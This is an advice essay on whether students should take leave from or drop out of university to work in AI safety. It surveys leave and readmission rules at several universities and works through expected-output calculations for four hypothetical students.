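MIT's deadline lets students on a summer placement wait until September to see whether the placement leads to a job. They have to discuss the plan with a dean first, so it would be sensible to book that meeting in the spring.

MIT has relaxed its rules on leaving and returning. In a report on how it handled withdrawals, MIT (2016) recommended replacing "withdrawal" and "readmission" with "leave" and "return", and letting students go for up to two years to take an opportunity or clear their heads. The Tech's *How to leave MIT (and come back)* (2016) reports that more than 30 students had used the new leave by that November, some of them for jobs and internships. It also reports that 98% of students who applied to return from leave succeeded under the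 new procedures, up from a historical average of about 70%, though the 98% excludes anyone who never applied to come back.

A Stanford student who forgets to extend a leave and doesn't enrol loses their active status but can still ask to return, and Stanford notes that some have resumed their degrees decades later. A student who files for permanent withdrawal has to apply again as a transfer student, and Stanford doesn't guarantee them a place. Altman's remark that he could always have gone back is therefore a bad guide for anyone who withdraws permanently today.

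Oxford is much stricter about reasons. Wadham College is sympathetic to students who are ill, bereaved or caring for someone, but otherwise considers only exceptional opportunities that can't wait, such as representing one's country in a sport or taking up academic work that the student's tutors support. A research fellowship might just qualify if a tutor argued for it, but independent study wouldn't. A student who stops without permission has withdrawn, and can't expect to return. Even with permission, students on a three-year course must normally take their exams within four years, according to the University of Oxford's *Changes in student status*.

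Some other European universities have looser rules on leave. The University of Basel lets students take up to two semesters off while staying enrolled at reduced fees, though not in their first semester or while writing a thesis (*Applying for a Leave of Absence*).

### What full withdrawal would add

These rules apply to the Atlanta student whose attention to classes was due to fall from 65% to 40% and then 15%. A reply to the student's essay suggests that they attend Georgia Tech. If full attention meant 40 hours a week (an illustrative figure), going from 40% to 15% would free ten hours, and going from 15% to zero would free only six more.

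The chance to move matters more than those six hours. The student points out that people in AI safety gather mostly around Berkeley and Washington, which makes Atlanta a drawback. But Georgia Tech's rules allow a student to move without withdrawing. A student who finishes the spring term in May can skip the summer and autumn and re-enrol in January, which leaves about eight months for Berkeley. Staying away for a full year would mean missing three terms and applying for readmission, which the student's department would have to recommend. Georgia Tech has a longer approved leave that avoids this, but it is for circumstances outside the student's control, such as military service, so a job in AI safety probably wouldn't qualify.

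The student would have had more time to return if they had gone to Emory, in the same city. Under Emory's *Readmission* policy, anyone who left in good academic standing is eligible to return within five years.

Coasting could hurt the student's grades, depending on what 15% means. Taking one course seriously would do no harm, but taking a full load with a seventh of the usual effort may lower their grades so much that they lose their good standing and can no longer return easily. One reader suggested an easier major instead, and guessed that the student could get good grades in mathematics or economics on about 15 hours a week. That would be more work than the student had planned, but it would keep both the degree and the option of a leave.

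The student's arguments aren't settled. The student had finished only one year, mostly of general and introductory courses, and called their belief in short timelines "pretty unprincipled". They listed their competence relative to other people as a reason both to leave and to stay. A term in Berkeley would help resolve that, since they would be working next to the people they were comparing themselves with. They had sensibly set a deadline, and expected to know what to do by the end of the semester.

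### Money, housing and insurance

A leave can cost money even when the university holds the student's place, depending mostly on when the student leaves. At Stanford, a student who requests a leave by the first day of classes gets a full tuition refund. The Harvard Crimson reported in 2020 that Harvard students who left in the middle of a term used up one of their eight semesters of financial aid and had to petition for another. A financial aid officer said the college approved most petitions, but according to the Crimson, her example of one it might not approve was for a student who left mid-semester to do a startup with a friend in the Bay Area. The college might see leaving mid-semester to join an AI safety group there as similar.

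Leaving late in the term can also delay the return. Students who leave after the tenth Monday normally can't enrol for the following term, according to Harvard's *Considering a leave of absence*. The simplest time to leave is between terms.

Students often have to start arranging their return months ahead. Harvard's *Returning from a leave* gave 1 February 2026 as the deadline for students coming back that autumn, so a student who left the previous September would have had about five months to decide whether to return then. MIT requires returning students to be up to date on their student account and loans, and to file their aid renewal on time even if it is due before their application to return.

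Repayments on American federal student loans usually start six months after a student stops studying at least half-time. A year's leave can include several months of repayments, so the student should ask the lender about postponing them. Scholarships from outside the university have their own rules about leave, which the student can ask for in writing.

Students who go on leave from MIT have to move out of their rooms within 72 hours, and MIT's *Leave of Absences for Undergraduates* doesn't guarantee them a room when they return. Stanford's *Leaves of Absence* advises students on the university's health plan to contact its insurance office before leaving. Many Americans under 26 can join a parent's plan, but one that covers only doctors near home may be of little use to a student who moves to California.

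British students may be able to keep some student finance during a break for illness, bereavement or another serious personal reason, according to *Student finance if you suspend or leave your course*, the government's guidance. Someone who pauses a degree to do research cannot count on any, and will have to reapply before a new academic year. Oxford students who take a break also lose their exemption from council tax, a local tax on housing, though they keep library access and can use the careers service to look for internships.

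### Going back after time away

Students often leave college because they have run out of money or failed their courses, so the share of all students who leave and eventually graduate would be a poor forecast for someone on a planned leave. A student on leave from Stanford has passed their courses and has a deadline for returning. Still, students with the right to return may not use it, and there seems to be no published graduation rate for those who took leave to work.

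One commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many people in AI safety write, left college after their first year to work at a startup and was glad they did. After about two years, they wanted to move from industry data science into AI safety and decided they needed more formal training in computer science and machine learning. They returned to college, transferring to a different university that suited them much better socially and academically, and had a far clearer idea of what they wanted to learn.

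This is a good outcome, but the commenter had a paid job to go to and found another university that would take them, and another student might not. Two years is also the longest leave that Stanford or MIT normally allows, so a student who took that long to notice a gap in their knowledge might be too late to return. It would have been quicker to ask someone in AI safety, within the first year, what a data scientist would still need to learn.

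### A written plan for one year

A leave can become permanent even when the university would let the student return. Leïa Ryan, one of the founders in the Wall Street Journal story, co-founded a startup during her second year at Yale, and it raised $600,000 that spring. Yale lets students take up to four terms away and ordinarily approves requests from those in good standing, according to its *J. Time Away and Return*. But Ryan expected her leave to become permanent because she felt that raising money was a promise to her investors. An alignment researcher could feel the same about a grant or a small team that depends on them.

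It is therefore worth deciding, before making such promises, what would justify staying away. The plan below is for a hypothetical MIT student who finishes their second year in May 2027, has a summer placement, and is offered six more months of paid work. The amounts and review dates are illustrative.

- Aim: by May 2028, complete one piece of research that someone outside the team has checked, and find out whether any employer will offer work lasting at least another year.
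- Leave: meet the dean in April 2027, and request two semesters of leave in early September, once the employer has put the offer in writing. Return in September 2028 unless the conditions below hold.
- Money: twelve months at $3,000 a month cost $36,000, and a reserve for two more months adds $6,000. Six months of take-home pay at $4,000 bring in $24,000, so the student needs $18,000 in savings or promised support before leaving.
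- 1 December 2027: ask the supervisor whether they would hire the student again. If the answer is no, find out why and apply elsewhere that month.
- 15 January 2028: start the application to return, join the housing waitlist and check the aid deadline, even if the work is going well.
- 1 May 2028: show the research to a lecturer at MIT and to an alignment researcher who has never worked with the student. Compare any offers with going back.
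- Conditions for staying away: a written offer of at least twelve months' funded work, and a supervisor with time for the student. Even then, ask MIT to lengthen the leave to four semesters before considering withdrawal.
- Conditions for stopping early: savings fall to $6,000 with no pay due, or the student has slept badly or dreaded the work for a month. A friend outside AI safety has a copy of the plan and permission to bring this up.

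## The weighing worked through for four students

A plan like that takes effort to write, so it helps to know first whether leaving is likely to lead to more alignment work than staying. The four students below are invented, and each has two years of study left.

- Owen has an offer of a full-time alignment job that starts now.
- Nora has no offer. She would take a year out to study alone and apply for jobs, then return to university if she didn't get one.
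- Felix is a foreign student in the United States. Without a degree he would have to go home and work remotely, where he expects to get 60% as much done.
- Paula has an offer like Owen's but wants to move into AI policy, where a degree counts for more.

The four students' inputs are illustrative and mostly the same as in the earlier examples. Each student does 30% of a full-time researcher's work while enrolled (s = 0.3). A degree makes Owen, Nora and Felix 20% more productive afterwards (m = 1.2), and Paula 50% more productive (m = 1.5). For each student, the working horizon T is equally likely to be 2, 5, 10 or 20 years.

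That spread is deliberately wide. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Benjamin Todd describes scenarios ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and explains why not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* argues that AGI forecasts are so unreliable that people should plan with probabilities spread more evenly across possible dates.

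The earlier calculation took it for granted that every graduate finds an alignment job. These students have only an 80% chance of one (q = 0.8), and do no alignment work if they don't find it. In years of full-time work, staying is therefore worth

0.3 × 2 + q × m × (T − 2)

### Owen, who has an offer

| Horizon | Work while enrolled | Years after graduation | Expected work after graduation (years × 0.8 × 1.2) | Staying, total | Leaving |
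|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 5 years | 0.6 | 3 | 2.88 | 3.48 | 5 |
| 10 years | 0.6 | 8 | 7.68 | 8.28 | 10 |
| 20 years | 0.6 | 18 | 17.28 | 17.88 | 20 |
| Average | 0.6 | 7.25 | 6.96 | 7.56 | 9.25 |

Leaving is the better choice for Owen over any length of time. Each year after graduation yields only 0.96 years of work on average, because there is a 20% chance that he never finds an alignment job, so he can't make up for the time he spent studying.

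But 80% is probably too low for Owen's chance of finding work after graduating, because someone an employer wants at 20 can usually find work at 22. If his chance is 95%, staying is worth 8.87 years, and the advantage of leaving falls from 1.69 years to about 0.4.

The 9.25 is also too high if the job doesn't last. Suppose it ends after two years and Owen then has an 80% chance of spending the rest of his horizon in alignment, the same chance he would have as a graduate. Leaving is worth 2 + 0.8 × 7.25 = 7.8, barely more than staying. If that chance is below 77%, staying is better.

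Data on fellowship alumni give a rough idea of how many people stay in the field. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in it. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships and gives a preliminary figure of around 80%. Many of these people were probably older and better qualified than a second-year student, so Owen shouldn't assume his chances are higher.

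The answer also changes if the employer promises to hold the job until Owen graduates. In that case q rises to 1 and staying is worth 9.3, slightly more than leaving. But an organisation that depends on grants may be unable to promise a job two years ahead. If there is a 10% chance that the promise falls through and leaves him without alignment work, staying is worth 8.43.

A leave of absence is easier to arrange. Suppose there is a 25% chance that Owen's job ends after a year. If he is on leave, he can go back and finish his degree, and his total is 7.77 years of work. If he has withdrawn and has only a 40% chance of another alignment job, his total is 1 + 0.4 × 8.25 = 4.3 years. The right to return therefore adds nearly 3.5 years if the job ends, or 0.87 on average, and he loses almost nothing by having it if the job continues. Owen should take the job on leave rather than withdraw.

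### Nora, who has no offer

Nora's year of independent study counts as 0.3 years of work, the same as a year at university. After that she either starts an alignment job or goes back for her remaining two years.

| Horizon | Finds a job after a year | Returns to university after a year | Never leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 years | 4.3 | 2.82 | 3.48 |
| 10 years | 9.3 | 7.62 | 8.28 |
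| 20 years | 19.3 | 17.22 | 17.88 |
| Average | 8.55 | 7.065 | 7.56 |

If p is her chance of finding a job, leaving is worth 7.065 + 1.485p. That equals 7.56 when p is one in three.

One in three is a high bar. MATS (2026) made offers to about 120 of roughly 2,200 applicants for its summer programme, or 5.5%. Pivotal, another research fellowship, typically accepts around 3%, and tells applicants that such rates shouldn't be the main factor in their decision. That is good advice about whether to apply, but not about whether to leave university.

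A fellowship isn't a lasting job either. If three-quarters of fellows stay in the field and Nora has no other way in, she needs a 44% chance of a fellowship to have a one-in-three chance of a job. With a 5% chance per application, she would need twelve applications if the outcomes were independent, but *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* also warns that they aren't.

Nora can make all of these applications while enrolled. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), one applicant recorded spending 22 hours applying to MATS, 13 of them on applications to particular mentors, and got no offer. Twelve applications of that length would take 264 hours, or about five hours a week for a year. The total would be lower, since the applicant found that most fellowship applications had similar questions and reused the polished answers.

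Applying full-time can also be miserable. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* describes someone who began moving into AI safety full-time in March 2025, spent about seven months mostly on applications, and found it quite discouraging. The post recommends doing the work instead of applying, but only to people who can motivate themselves and have enough money to fall back on, so Nora would need both before following that advice.

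The year might help her even if she doesn't find a job. If what she learned raised her chance of getting a job after graduation from 80% to more than 86%, taking the year out would be worth it even if she had no chance of an immediate job. But a year of rejections might also show that 80% was too optimistic. If her chance after a failed year were 70%, p would need to be 56% for leaving to break even.

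All of this depends on Nora being able to return. If a failed year meant no degree and no alignment work at all, p would have to be 88%.

*Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* is mostly about mid-career people, who have more to lose than Nora, but its advice on grants suits her well. It suggests applying for a grant to fund the career change, and staying put if a major funder refuses. Nora could apply this autumn. A grant would pay her rent and give her some evidence that p is higher than the acceptance rates suggest. Without one, she should stay and keep applying.

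### Felix, who would lose his right to work

If Felix leaves and works from home at 60% of full output for the whole horizon, he gets 0.6 × 9.25 = 5.55, against 7.56 for staying. He would need to reach 82% of full output at home to break even.

The two options are closer in value if his degree gives him only temporary access to American jobs. Suppose Felix graduates in a science subject, works in the United States for three years, fails to get a longer visa and goes home. If he still has the degree's 20% advantage there but works at 60% of full output, staying at university is worth 5.64, almost the same as leaving. His decision depends on his chance of getting a longer visa, which he can discuss with an immigration lawyer now.

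He could also look for work in a third country. An offer from a London organisation that can sponsor him without a degree would put him in almost the same position as Owen, except that a leave of absence might be harder to use.

For now, Felix should stay and do more alignment work while enrolled. If he raised his output from 30% to 60% of full-time, as Jurković's choice of courses was meant to allow, staying would be worth 8.16. *College life with short AGI timelines* also describes how Jurković coped with compulsory classes that seemed useless, by reminding himself that passing them let him stay in the country.

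### Paula, who wants to work in policy

For Paula, staying is worth 0.6 + 0.8 × 1.5 × 7.25 = 9.3, and leaving is worth 9.25. The difference is less than three weeks of full-time work over an average horizon of more than nine years.

Policy work isn't a steady stream either. *Policy career planning in the age of imminent* argues that if superintelligence is near, a few critical windows may account for most of a person's impact, and nobody can reliably predict when they will open. Suppose a single window opens at some point in the next ten years. Paula could contribute 1 unit if she had left university, 0.3 if she was still enrolled, and an average of 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 if she had graduated.

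If the window is equally likely to open in any year, there is a 20% chance that it opens before Paula graduates. Staying is then worth 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 1.2 = 1.02, which is still a near tie. If that chance is above 22%, leaving is better. Paula may know something that helps her estimate it, such as when a legislature plans to vote on an AI bill and whether her employer will advise on it.

### Which changes reverse the answers

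The next table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time. The figures for Owen, Felix and Paula are years of full-time work, and Nora's are the chance she would need of getting a job.

| Change | Owen | Nora | Felix | Paula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leave by 1.69 | Leave if p is above 33% | Stay by 2.01 | Stay by 0.05 |
| Output while enrolled rises to 0.6 | Leave by 1.09 | Leave if p is above 59% | Stay by 2.61 | Stay by 0.65 |
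| Chance of a job after graduating falls to 50% | Leave by 4.30 | Leave if p is above 6% | Leave by 0.60 | Leave by 3.21 |
| A job after graduating is certain | Stay by 0.05 | Stay | Stay by 3.75 | Stay by 2.23 |
| The degree doesn't raise productivity | Leave by 2.85 | Leave if p is above 15% | Stay by 0.85 | Leave by 2.85 |
| The two-year horizon has a 50% chance | Leave by 1.59 | Leave if p is above 27% | Stay by 1.14 | Leave by 0.43 |
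| Work found without a degree lasts two years, with an 80% chance of more | Leave by 0.24 | Stay | Stay by 2.88 | Stay by 1.50 |

The chance of a job after graduating matters most. Setting it at one extreme reverses Owen's answer, and setting it at the other reverses Felix's and Paula's. Little evidence supports the 80%, and it may be far too high for an ordinary graduate. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* classed 6% of roles as open to newcomers, including roles that asked for up to two years' experience.

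A student shouldn't respond to a hard job market by leaving without a job, even though a lower chance of finding alignment work after graduating makes a degree look less useful and leaving look better. If only half of graduates like Nora find alignment work, she probably has a much smaller chance of finding it without a degree, so even the 6% in her column is harder to reach than it looks.

In a note dated 17 November 2026 on *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, Jurković moved his median for AGI to around the end of 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. A student who followed him might give the two-year horizon a 50% chance and split the rest equally among the other three horizons. Those probabilities reverse only Paula's answer. Owen still leaves, Felix is still better off staying, and Nora needs a 27% chance of a job instead of 33%.

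### What the totals leave out

Owen would start earning two years sooner, but if AI develops slowly, his lack of a degree could cost him roughly the $405,000 in the earlier example. Nora would pay for her year out herself unless she got a grant. A reader of *Arguments for and against me dropping out* said that a respectable degree and access to the usual recruitment of third- and fourth-year students were a pretty good insurance policy against slow AI.

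The output totals don't include this loss. Over a 20-year horizon, Owen does more alignment work by leaving, but he might want to change careers at 35 and find that employers in other fields care about his missing degree. He may think the extra alignment work is worth that risk, but he should at least know that he bears it himself.

Family can matter too. The Canadian graduate who replied to Jurković felt leaving to work on alignment would have been harder to explain to relatives who didn't believe AI was an immediate danger. That difficulty isn't a reason to stay for two years, but a student whose parents would stop paying the rent, or whose family depends on their future salary, has a practical problem regardless of how productive they expect to be.

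Enjoying university is a good reason to stay, and it's just as good if time is short. The Canadian graduate took introductory Japanese for fun, partly because of their short timelines and fear of catastrophe. The reader who recommended a degree as insurance had enjoyed college so much that they were tempted to do an MBA just to get some of the experience back. A student who hates university can count that in favour of leaving.

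Health matters most for Nora, who would spend the year without colleagues and might receive a lot of rejections. Jurković found it "uniquely sanity-preserving" to spend time with friends who also expected AGI in the coming decades. If Nora's friends who share that expectation are at her university, leaving could make the year lonelier and less productive.

### Settling a near tie

These considerations should decide the matter for Paula, because her 0.05-year advantage from staying is far smaller than the likely errors in her inputs. If she did 27% of a full-time researcher's work while enrolled instead of 30%, leaving would come out ahead, and she can't estimate her own output that precisely.

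A reversible choice has an advantage because Paula can learn more before she commits. If she took the job on a year's leave from university, going back afterwards would give a total of 9.33 and keeping the job would give 9.25, so she would lose almost no output by taking the year. While on leave, she could ask policy employers how much the degree would help.

Suppose she will find out whether the degree would make her 20% or 80% more productive, and the two are equally likely. If the answer is 20%, she keeps the job and gets 9.25. If it is 80%, she returns and gets 10.89. The average is 10.07, about 0.7 years more than she could expect from choosing now and sticking to it. This gain from being able to change her mind is about fifteen times the gap between the two options she was comparing.

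Staying could also be irreversible, since Paula may never get this offer again. If her university refuses a leave and the employer won't wait, she has to give up either her place or the job. She should then ask which would be harder to replace, and give more weight to money, family and how she wants to spend the next two years.

### How far to trust the numbers

The values of s, m, q and p are guesses. Nobody has measured how much a degree improves alignment research. A student is also likely to guess in favour of whatever they already want to do. They can reduce this bias by writing down each value before working out the totals, and asking a mentor and someone outside the field to do the same. If the three people's results favour different choices, the calculation hasn't settled the question.

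The method also assumes that every year of work is equally useful and that a graduate has the same chance of a job at every horizon. But AI could take over junior research before these students graduate, which would hurt Owen's prospects as well as theirs. The inputs also affect one another, since an offer now is evidence of a good chance of one later, and a long run of rejections is evidence of a poor chance.

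Most importantly, these totals measure output, not risk reduced. If another candidate would have done Owen's job nearly as well, most of the work in his 9.25 years would have been done without him. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* models the gap between individual and collective benefit by assuming that a few applicants are far better than the rest. In this model, the field does best with around 11,600 applicants, but more than 178,000 have a personal reason to apply. Those figures come from invented inputs, as the students' totals do, but the gap between individual and collective benefit is real. Nora's attempt could be a good bet for her and still add almost nothing to the field.

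The type of work matters even more. Two years spent on a test that no company uses, or on making a dangerous model more capable, would still count as two years of output for Owen. Before he compares 9.25 with 7.56, he needs a good reason to think this job would make AI safer.
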